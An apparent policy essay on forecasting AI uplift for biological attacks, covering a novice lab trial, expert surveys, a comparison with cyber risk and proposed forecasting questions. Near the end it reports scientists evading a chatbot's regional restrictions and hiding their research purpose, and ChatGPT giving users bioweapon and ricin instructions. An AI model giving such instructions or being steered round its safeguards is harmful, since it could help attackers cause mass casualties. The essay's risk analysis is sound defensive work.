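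Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked without human guidance. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a harmless laboratory virus. These represent the main steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

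Four participants with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it. The difference was not statistically significant. The clearest sign of a benefit came from the cell task, which 68.8% completed with AI and 55.3% without. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the difference on this task was statistically significant.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks. In this analysis, which they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, the range with an estimated 95% chance of containing the true value, runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect or even made success less likely. They estimated the chance that AI helped at about 86%.

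Participants with AI also got further before they failed. A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. If a real attacker had months instead of eight weeks, this faster progress might lead to more successes, but the trial ended too early to tell.

The trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

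Hong and colleagues' study is much better evidence against a very large benefit. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest fivefold uplift as an example of an effect big enough to worry about, and recommend testing whether the data exclude it, which Hong and colleagues' interval does. The study's main result also makes a large absolute gain unlikely, since a rough 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from 10 percentage points lower with AI to 7 points higher.

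These conclusions apply to novices using models from mid-2025. GPT-5 became available to participants only in the last weeks of the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last few days. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it cannot show whether a novice could complete a whole project alone.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands

There are two main explanations for why high test scores did not lead to laboratory success. One is that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. Participants' opinions give this some support, since both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch someone work, more helpful than any single AI model. The other is that the models gave novices bad advice.

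*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined the second explanation using the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. It focused on the DNA task, which begins with choosing the right fragments and a suitable way to join them. A model can help with this step without any hands-on lab work.

In the original trial, 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials appeared to have requested the correct ones. But many had requested several fragments, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 33 used the right fragments in their last attempt, and four of those chose an unsuitable method. Twelve of the remaining 29 (41%) succeeded.

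If all 60 had made the right choices and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Mistaken advice still seems to explain a substantial part of the failure on this task, though more than half of those who chose correctly also failed.

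Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and give better answers to badly written questions, so they think a new trial could show greater uplift. Better advice on one step doesn't guarantee that, because participants also had to grow cells and produce a virus.

### Past attacks

Few biological attacks are on record, and the best-known ones took place long before modern language models. In 1984 followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, making about 750 people ill but killing nobody. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, with no known deaths. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which did kill people, used the chemical weapon sarin. In 2001 letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. The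 FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial.

These cases suggest that information was not always the main obstacle. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but failed to make its biological weapons work. If the FBI was right about the letters, the sender already had the skills and access that a novice would want from AI. Chan and colleagues warn that such insiders can bypass many checks, so safeguards on AI models do less to stop them.

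A plot in which someone consulted a chatbot would need the same grading as the computer intrusions. Investigators could use chat logs to prove what the plotter asked, but they would also have to find out what the plotter made and whether a search engine would have helped as much. A banned account is weaker evidence, because a student or novelist can ask alarming questions too.

Chan and colleagues cite a review of specialised AI tools for biology, in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. People can run these tools on their own computers, so there would be no account to ban if someone misused them.

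### Why a quiet period says little

Even a perfect record of attacks would reveal a change in risk very slowly. If attacks occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of a quiet period is:

Chance of no attack in t years = e^(−rate × t)

If there is normally one attack a decade and AI doubles that rate, the chance of seeing none in five years falls only from 61% to 37%. Someone who initially thought a doubling was as likely as no change should still give a doubling a 38% chance after five years without an attack.

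A single attack would also be weak evidence of a doubled rate. The chance of at least one attack in five years is 39% at the normal rate and 63% at the doubled rate, so seeing one would raise the same person's estimate from 50% to only 62%. She would have to wait 15 years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack at the doubled rate, and AI models would have changed many times by then.

The evidence would be stronger if investigators could show how AI had contributed to a particular attack. They can't do this by counting attacks alone, so forecasters use tests and trials to estimate the risk.

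### Forecasts before and after the virology milestone

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, July 2025) reports the results of a Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The survey's VCT milestone was an AI model matching the best of five teams of virologists. o3 reached it years earlier than most participants expected.

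The table below combines this survey with the one by Parry and colleagues, who asked 77 people about the laboratory trial. Both surveys concern the year 2028, but the first covers only epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, while the second also counts outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage.

| Condition | Median forecast of risk | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | Forecasting Research Institute |
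| AI matches the top team on the VCT | 1.5% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| The same, with stronger AI safeguards and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| None, before the trial results | 0.3% | Parry and colleagues |
| None, after the trial results | 0.2% | Parry and colleagues |
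| A new trial finds 25% success with AI and 5% without | 0.7% | Parry and colleagues |

In the first survey, experts thought a high VCT score would raise the risk at least as much as AI that enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The second development should be far more alarming, because it involves making the virus and not just answering questions about it. Experts may have assumed that a model with such a high score would have many other dangerous abilities.

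The second survey suggests that respondents to the first read too much into the score. It began in August 2025 or later, after o3 had reached the milestone, but its median forecast was 0.3%, not the fivefold increase to 1.5% that the first survey had implied. This is not a direct test of the earlier forecast, because the respondents were different people and some may not have known about o3's result.

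Among Parry and colleagues' respondents, virologists made the predictions furthest from the trial's results. The median virologist predicted that 30% of participants would finish the core tasks without AI and 40% with it. Superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%, much closer to the actual 6.6% and 5.2%. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

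Righetti, also a senior author of the laboratory trial, modeled the risk of attacks by individuals or very small groups. He asked what would happen if AI enabled another 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. In his model, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

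In Righetti's calculation, the number of people able to make a virus and avoid being stopped grows elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic grows only about sevenfold. This is because most of the newly capable people have no advanced training in biology, and he assumes they are less likely to attempt an attack than biologists with doctorates. His 90% range for the higher risk is 0.15% to 13% a year, so a reader who accepts his method could still consider the danger modest or severe.

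Judging by the trial, AI had probably not reached Righetti's laboratory threshold by mid-2025, since the rough interval for the difference in completion rates excludes a 10-point gain and the trial's tasks were simpler than making influenza. But the participants were mostly students rather than graduates, and people with more training may get more from the same advice.

### The sceptics and their critics

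Before these trials, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) argued that the evidence did not support popular fears. Some of the researchers worked for AI companies, including Cohere and Mistral, but most worked at universities or other research organisations. They reviewed studies of two possible dangers: chatbots that help people find information and plan attacks, and specialised biological tools that help people design harmful agents.

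An early study had students without scientific training use chatbots to plan a biological attack, and concluded that AI could make dangerous pathogens widely accessible. But it had no comparison group using only the internet. Later studies by RAND, with 45 participants, and OpenAI, with 100, included such a group. Neither found a statistically significant benefit from AI.

Peppin and colleagues also stressed that information is only an early part of an attack. An attacker must still obtain materials, make the agent in a laboratory and release it successfully. They therefore wanted researchers to study every stage of an attack, and thought specialised biological tools deserved more attention than general chatbots.

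Vaccaro and colleagues argue that a non-significant result can't rule out a dangerous effect unless researchers show that the study could have detected one. Peppin and colleagues acknowledged that the early studies had limited samples but still concluded that chatbots did not meaningfully increase the risk, which was more than those studies could establish.

Another reply is that the models have improved. Zhang and colleagues found a fourfold gain, which contradicts the view that AI adds little to an internet search, at least for biology problems worked on a computer. The evidence on specialised tools has also changed. Chan and colleagues report that researchers used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked. But no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in a laboratory.

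Critics also argue that people overstate how much tacit knowledge protects against attacks. Chan and colleagues describe one such analysis, in which researchers found that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. This doesn't show whether a novice could follow the guidance. Of the 29 participants who had a workable plan, with the right DNA fragments and method, 17 failed.

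Peppin and colleagues' view of information therefore looks weaker now, while their point about the rest of the chain has held up better. In mid-2025, AI could outperform virologists on a written test but gave novices only modest help in a laboratory. The main dispute now is whether 2026 models have narrowed that gap.

Repeating the laboratory trial could detect a large change. Parry and colleagues' respondents expected only 7% of novices with AI to finish the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. If the true rates were 25% with AI and 5% without, a trial of the same size would have roughly a 90% chance of detecting the difference. But if AI raised the rate only from 6.6% to 11%, researchers would need about 650 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

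## Which lessons carry over from cyber to biology

Laboratory trials take months and biological attacks are rare, so people may look to the cyber record for an early indication of what will happen in biology. SecureBio, the organisation behind the Bio Capabilities Index, argues that AI models developed dangerous cyber abilities first and are now developing biological ones. It says Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting software flaws should not have shocked governments, because security experts had watched models pass the relevant milestones for years. It expects a similar moment in biology.

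SecureBio also thinks the biological version will be harder to recognise. A model can find a flaw, write an exploit and run it entirely on a computer, but someone who wants to use a pathogen needs materials, equipment and laboratory work. SecureBio therefore expects a spectrum of uplift, with no clear line between safe and dangerous models. Policymakers may misjudge which models are dangerous, as well as when they will arrive.

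SecureBio bases its forecast partly on the relationship between models' cyber and biological capabilities. That relationship is a good reason to expect biology scores to keep rising, but it is weak evidence about harm. New models tend to improve at most things at once, so both sets of scores would rise even if only the cyber skills were useful to an attacker. A reader commenting on SecureBio's post asked how anyone could prove that a higher index score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory. SecureBio proposes independent testing, standard tests and limits on who can use advanced biological capabilities, which may be sensible but would not provide that proof.

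Peppin and colleagues, who were sceptical in 2024, would say that the analogy between cyber and biology fails because information is only an early part of a biological attack and physical work must follow. But they also said that dismissing the danger altogether would be irresponsible. SecureBio accepts that the physical work is necessary, so the two sides mainly disagree about how useful AI help is while that work remains hard.

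### When AI improves only some stages

Suppose an attack has five stages, each with a 50% chance of success, and AI raises that chance to 80% at every stage where it helps. Each improved stage then multiplies the overall chance of success by 1.6.

| Stages AI improves | Overall chance of success | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | – |
| Two | 8.0% | 2.6 times |
| Four | 20.5% | 6.6 times |

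A cyberattack may be closer to the four-stage case, because nearly all of it happens on computers. A biological attack is closer to the two-stage case if AI helps only with planning and design. Even perfect help at those two stages would only quadruple the overall chance of success, to 12.5%, because the attacker would still have to get through the other three.

The example also shows a limit to the sceptics' argument. Hard physical stages are a good reason to think the risk is small, but they don't show that AI leaves it unchanged. Suppose the three physical stages are much harder, with a 10% chance of success each. Improving the other two still makes overall success 2.6 times as likely, raising it from 0.025% to 0.064%.

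The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is a counterpart in biology. Novices with AI had higher success rates than those without it on every task except DNA assembly, but one fewer completed all three core tasks. DNA assembly was one of those three, so better results at growing cells could not make up for it. A difference of one person is too small to be evidence that AI hindered the novices, but the trial shows how one weak stage can cancel progress elsewhere.

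Some researchers doubt that the physical stages will remain a barrier to AI-assisted misuse for long. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* questions how much tacit knowledge matters, partly by citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes master difficult practical work. But the paper chose someone who succeeded, and making explosives requires different skills from keeping cells alive.

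AISI has more direct evidence on biology. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. AISI also found that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The almost fivefold gain was in writing plans, so it is compatible with the small effect that Hong and colleagues measured on completed work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that untrained people often lack skill more than knowledge. On present evidence, AI clearly improves the planning stages and may improve some of the physical ones, so biology is nearer the two-stage case for now.

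### Milestones before misuse

In cyber, several benchmark milestones came before misuse that required similar skills. This lesson carries over to biology, but we can no longer learn much from the best-known milestone there. OpenAI's o3 outperformed most virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test in early 2025, so any future AI-assisted attack will come after that result, even if the test had nothing to do with the attack.

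Biology tests used to be more informative because models did badly on them. METR (2026) explains that companies could cite scores below those of human experts as a reason to rule out serious risk. Now that models beat experts on most such tests, a high score doesn't show whether the risk is serious. A new milestone would be useful only if models had not yet reached it and it tested a skill closer to running a laboratory project.

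### Lead times in months

The known cyber lead times ranged from minus five months to 19 months, which is too wide for precise planning even in cyber. They can't be used to estimate lead times in biology, where somebody must first want to carry out an attack and then do slow physical work.

A long average wait for an attack is no reason to delay precautions, because the first one could still come soon. In his risk model, Righetti assumes that about a fifth of attacks by individuals or very small groups would grow into an epidemic. Dividing his yearly chance of an epidemic by a fifth gives about one attack every 130 years at his baseline, and one every 19 years if AI had made many more people capable of making a virus and had helped them plan. At the higher rate, there is an even chance that the first attack is more than 13 years away, but also a 5% chance that it comes within a year.

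Slow trial and error could add months more. Suppose, as an invented example, each attempt at a difficult step has a 10% chance of success, so an attacker needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Made one after another, those attempts would take less than three days if each were a quick, three-hour computer intrusion, but ten months if each were a two-week experiment. A laboratory can run several experiments at once, but each one uses up materials and gives other people another chance to notice.

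AI may shorten this work somewhat. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, but the time taken on the other tasks did not differ significantly. Six days is a modest saving in an eight-week project, whereas AI agents in some cyber cases did in hours what would have taken a person much longer.

### Skill without adoption

Tests of hacking skill did not show which tools criminals would choose. Biology tests have the same weakness, and it matters more there because far fewer people want to release a pathogen, which brings no income comparable to what cybercrime can routinely earn.

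For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with long laboratory experience about why attacks are so rare. One reason is that pathogens make poor weapons. An attacker can't control when or where a virus spreads, and vaccinating their own side first would be hard to hide. For most purposes a bomb, a gun or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable. AI makes several of these alternatives easier too, so it may not make biology more attractive by comparison.

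This argument works best for attackers who want a controlled result. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible may not mind that a virus spreads unpredictably, and the Aum Shinrikyo cult tried biological weapons even though other weapons were available. Still, such people are rare, so many years could pass without an attack even after a large gain in ability.

Experts also disagree widely about how many people could do the work now. Olvera reports two estimates for the United States:

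- Matt Sharkey of RAND put the number in universities at 6,000 to 10,000, and thought that including private companies might raise it by a further 1.5 to three times.
- Michael Montague, a biosecurity researcher, started with 400,000 to 700,000 people. He assumed that one in ten knew how to carry out a crucial late step, one in ten laboratories had the right equipment, and one person in 100 could work there unsupervised for long enough. That left 40 to 70 people.

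They disagreed mainly about how hard the late step is and whether colleagues would notice someone using a laboratory at night. By multiplying, Montague also treats his three conditions as independent. If the people who know the late step tend to work in well-equipped laboratories, his estimate is too low.

The calculation still helps show what AI might change. If a model could teach the late step to everyone, Montague's estimate would rise tenfold, to between 400 and 700 people. Nearly all of the original group would still lack the necessary equipment or privacy. A biology benchmark might detect a model's ability to teach the step, but it would not measure people's access to a laboratory.

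### Thresholds declared after harm

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber almost five months after Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. In biology, Anthropic did not wait for a similar incident. It turned on stricter safeguards against helping with biological and other weapons of mass destruction when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It called this a precaution, prompted by the model's improving test results. The lesson about late thresholds therefore applies less to biology so far, though other companies may be less careful.

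If a company acts early, nobody may ever learn whether its threshold was in the right place. The trial that began a month later found at most a modest benefit for novices. That doesn't make the precaution a mistake, because novices are only one group of possible attackers and the potential damage is enormous. Righetti's central estimate is 2.5 million deaths if an attack grows into an epidemic. He equates 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion, so one such epidemic would cost roughly $21 trillion. That is the same as the damage from 25 million successful ransomware attacks in the model by Murray and colleagues. A company can adjust its threshold after a few early ransomware cases, but a single epidemic would do too much damage for it to wait and learn that way.

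Defenders also have less time to repair weaknesses in biology than in cybersecurity. Organisations with early access to Mythos Preview could fix flaws in their own systems before its wider release. The human immune system can't be patched this way, and developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than updating a program. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* reports that Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND similarly found in August 2025 that biology currently favours the attacker.

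Some biological defences can change more quickly. A company that makes DNA to order, for example, can update the software that screens its orders. *Lessons from Cybersecurity for Biological AI Safety* warns that screening against a fixed list of known threats may miss new pathogens, and recommends adopting practices from computer security, such as sharing information about threats and assuming that some attackers will get through. These lessons about defence could be right even if cyber is a poor guide to when a biological attack will happen.

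How early a developer must act also depends on whether it can reverse a decision. METR points out that if a trial finds a danger after release, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs itself, but not on one whose weights people have already downloaded. Safeguards can also take months to build, so METR advises companies to start before a trial shows they are needed. A threshold that depends on trial results could work for a closed model but come too late for an open one.

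### Usage records before damage

This lesson might work better in biology than in cyber. Some ARTEX intrusions took less than three hours, but someone trying to make a pathogen would probably need weeks or months of laboratory work after their first questions to a chatbot.

Anthropic's September 2026 account of misuse covers biology as well as cyberattacks. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports five biological cases, after which the company banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the scientists evaded regional restrictions and hid the purpose of their research. In May, one of them sought help with a grant application for experiments on chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes. Such work can lead to a vaccine, but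 it can also produce a more dangerous virus. Anthropic was unsure what the scientists intended.

Mediafax's *ChatGPT a oferit instrucțiuni despre crearea armelor biologice*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that in early 2026 several users asked ChatGPT about making biological weapons or poisons and received instructions. One asked about the poison ricin and mentioned killing their parents. OpenAI banned the accounts but did not alert the authorities, and no federal law required it to. People who knew of such requests to several companies' chatbots could not tell whether the users were really trying to make weapons or poisons or were testing what the chatbots would answer.

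The scarcity of attackers makes these records harder to interpret. Suppose a million people a year ask a model advanced biology questions and ten of them are planning an attack. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others will produce nine real warnings and about 1,000 false ones. If 10,000 of the million were malicious, as might be true of users asking about hacking, about 90% of the same filter's warnings would be correct. These figures are invented, but they show why the same filter could be useful for cyber and overwhelm investigators in biology with false warnings.

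Usage records can reveal suspicious activity before any damage occurs, but investigators will often need evidence from outside the chat, such as an order for materials. The lesson from cyber carries over only in part. Because the records don't cover privately run models, a year without reported cases would be weak evidence that nobody had tried.

### Better questions for forecasters

These lessons suggest how to improve on questions such as this one:

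*Will an AI model match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test before 2030?*

The question has a clear subject and a deadline, and it resembles one that the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts. The test has 322 questions, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. But when o3 answered enough to reach the milestone, forecasters did not learn whether it would help a novice in a laboratory, whether anyone would use it for an attack, or whether they had estimated the resulting danger correctly.

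A better set of questions would ask about each of these separately. The examples below use thresholds chosen to be difficult but possible to check.

| Question | What a yes would show | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark:** By the end of 2027, will a model meet 70% of the criteria in LabBench, without hints and with its safeguards off? | Models have become much better at choosing the next experiment | Whether a novice could carry out that experiment |
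| **Laboratory trial:** Will the first large repeat of the trial by Hong and colleagues, if published by the end of 2028, find a statistically significant increase in core-task completion with AI? | AI helps novices do the physical work | Whether they could obtain materials, or would want to attack |
| **Misuse attempt:** By the end of 2028, will a court, government or AI company publish evidence that someone used AI to plan a biological attack and took a physical step towards it? | At least one attacker has adopted AI for this purpose | Whether AI made a difference, or the attack could have worked |
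| **Harm:** What is the chance that a deliberate release causes an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2029, given a yes, and given a no, to each question above? | How much forecasters think each result matters | Whether they are right |

LabBench makes a better milestone than the virology test because the best agent met only about 41% of LabBench's criteria in September 2026. As with Cybench, a question about LabBench should specify the scaffold, the number of attempts and the scoring method. A second question should cover when an open-weight model will reach the same level, because a company cannot withdraw such a model once it is released.

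The forecasting question about the trial should set a minimum number of participants. METR gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger gain that would matter for policy. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, a trial needs about 150 people in each group, twice as many as the previous trial, to have a 95% chance of detecting a gain that large. With fewer people, a "no" answer might only reflect a trial that was too small. Forecasters should also estimate the size of the gain, because a gain of less than 15 points could still produce a "yes" answer.

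There may be no such trial to settle the question. The last one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four leading models came out while it ran. METR still thinks the shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money, and suggests running trials about twice a year to check whether benchmarks remain a good guide. Forecasters should separately estimate the chance that somebody publishes a suitable trial by the deadline, so that they don't treat a missing result as reassuring.

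METR notes that trials may underestimate what an attacker could do, because participants are still learning to use the models, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for help. Trials could also overestimate it by supplying participants with materials. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) warns that varied biological data and tacit knowledge make it hard to set a credible baseline for measuring uplift. Repeating the same tasks would reduce this problem, because researchers now know roughly how many novices succeed at them without AI.

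The misuse question requires a physical step because chat logs alone leave too much doubt. The chikungunya grant application would count only if investigators established intent to cause harm. The user's question about ricin would require the same evidence of intent, plus proof that the user had tried to obtain materials or make the poison. The final wording must also specify whether poisons made by living things count, because ricin can kill but cannot cause an epidemic.

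The harm question covers only deliberate releases. Parry and colleagues also counted laboratory accidents in their survey, which makes it harder to tell how much of the risk came from attackers. Their respondents' median forecast was 1.3% if half of the novices with AI succeeded in a future trial, and 0.7% if a quarter did.

Conditional forecasts have one advantage that doesn't depend on waiting for an epidemic, which is that anyone can check whether they fit together. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that the trial will find a significant gain, and puts the risk of an epidemic at 0.7% if it does and 0.2% if it does not. Her overall estimate should be:

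0.2 × 0.7% + 0.8 × 0.2% = 0.3%

If a forecaster's overall and conditional estimates are inconsistent, at least one of them is wrong. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, someone who put the overall risk at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if models reached the virology milestone by early 2026, could have given that milestone at most a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. When o3 reached it, she should have raised her overall estimate to about 1.5% or identified what she had got wrong. A conditional forecast still doesn't isolate the effect of one skill, because a model that passes a hard biology test will probably have improved in other ways too.

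If models pass the benchmark but a large trial finds little benefit, the sceptics are probably right that practical skill still holds novices back. If the trial finds a large gain but no attempts come to light, either few people want to attack or investigators are missing those who do. If the trial finds little benefit but an attempt is later documented, that would suggest the trial studied the wrong people. GTG-1002 was a skilled group that used AI to do more, and a trained biologist might benefit in a similar way. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, although it expects these trials to be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.
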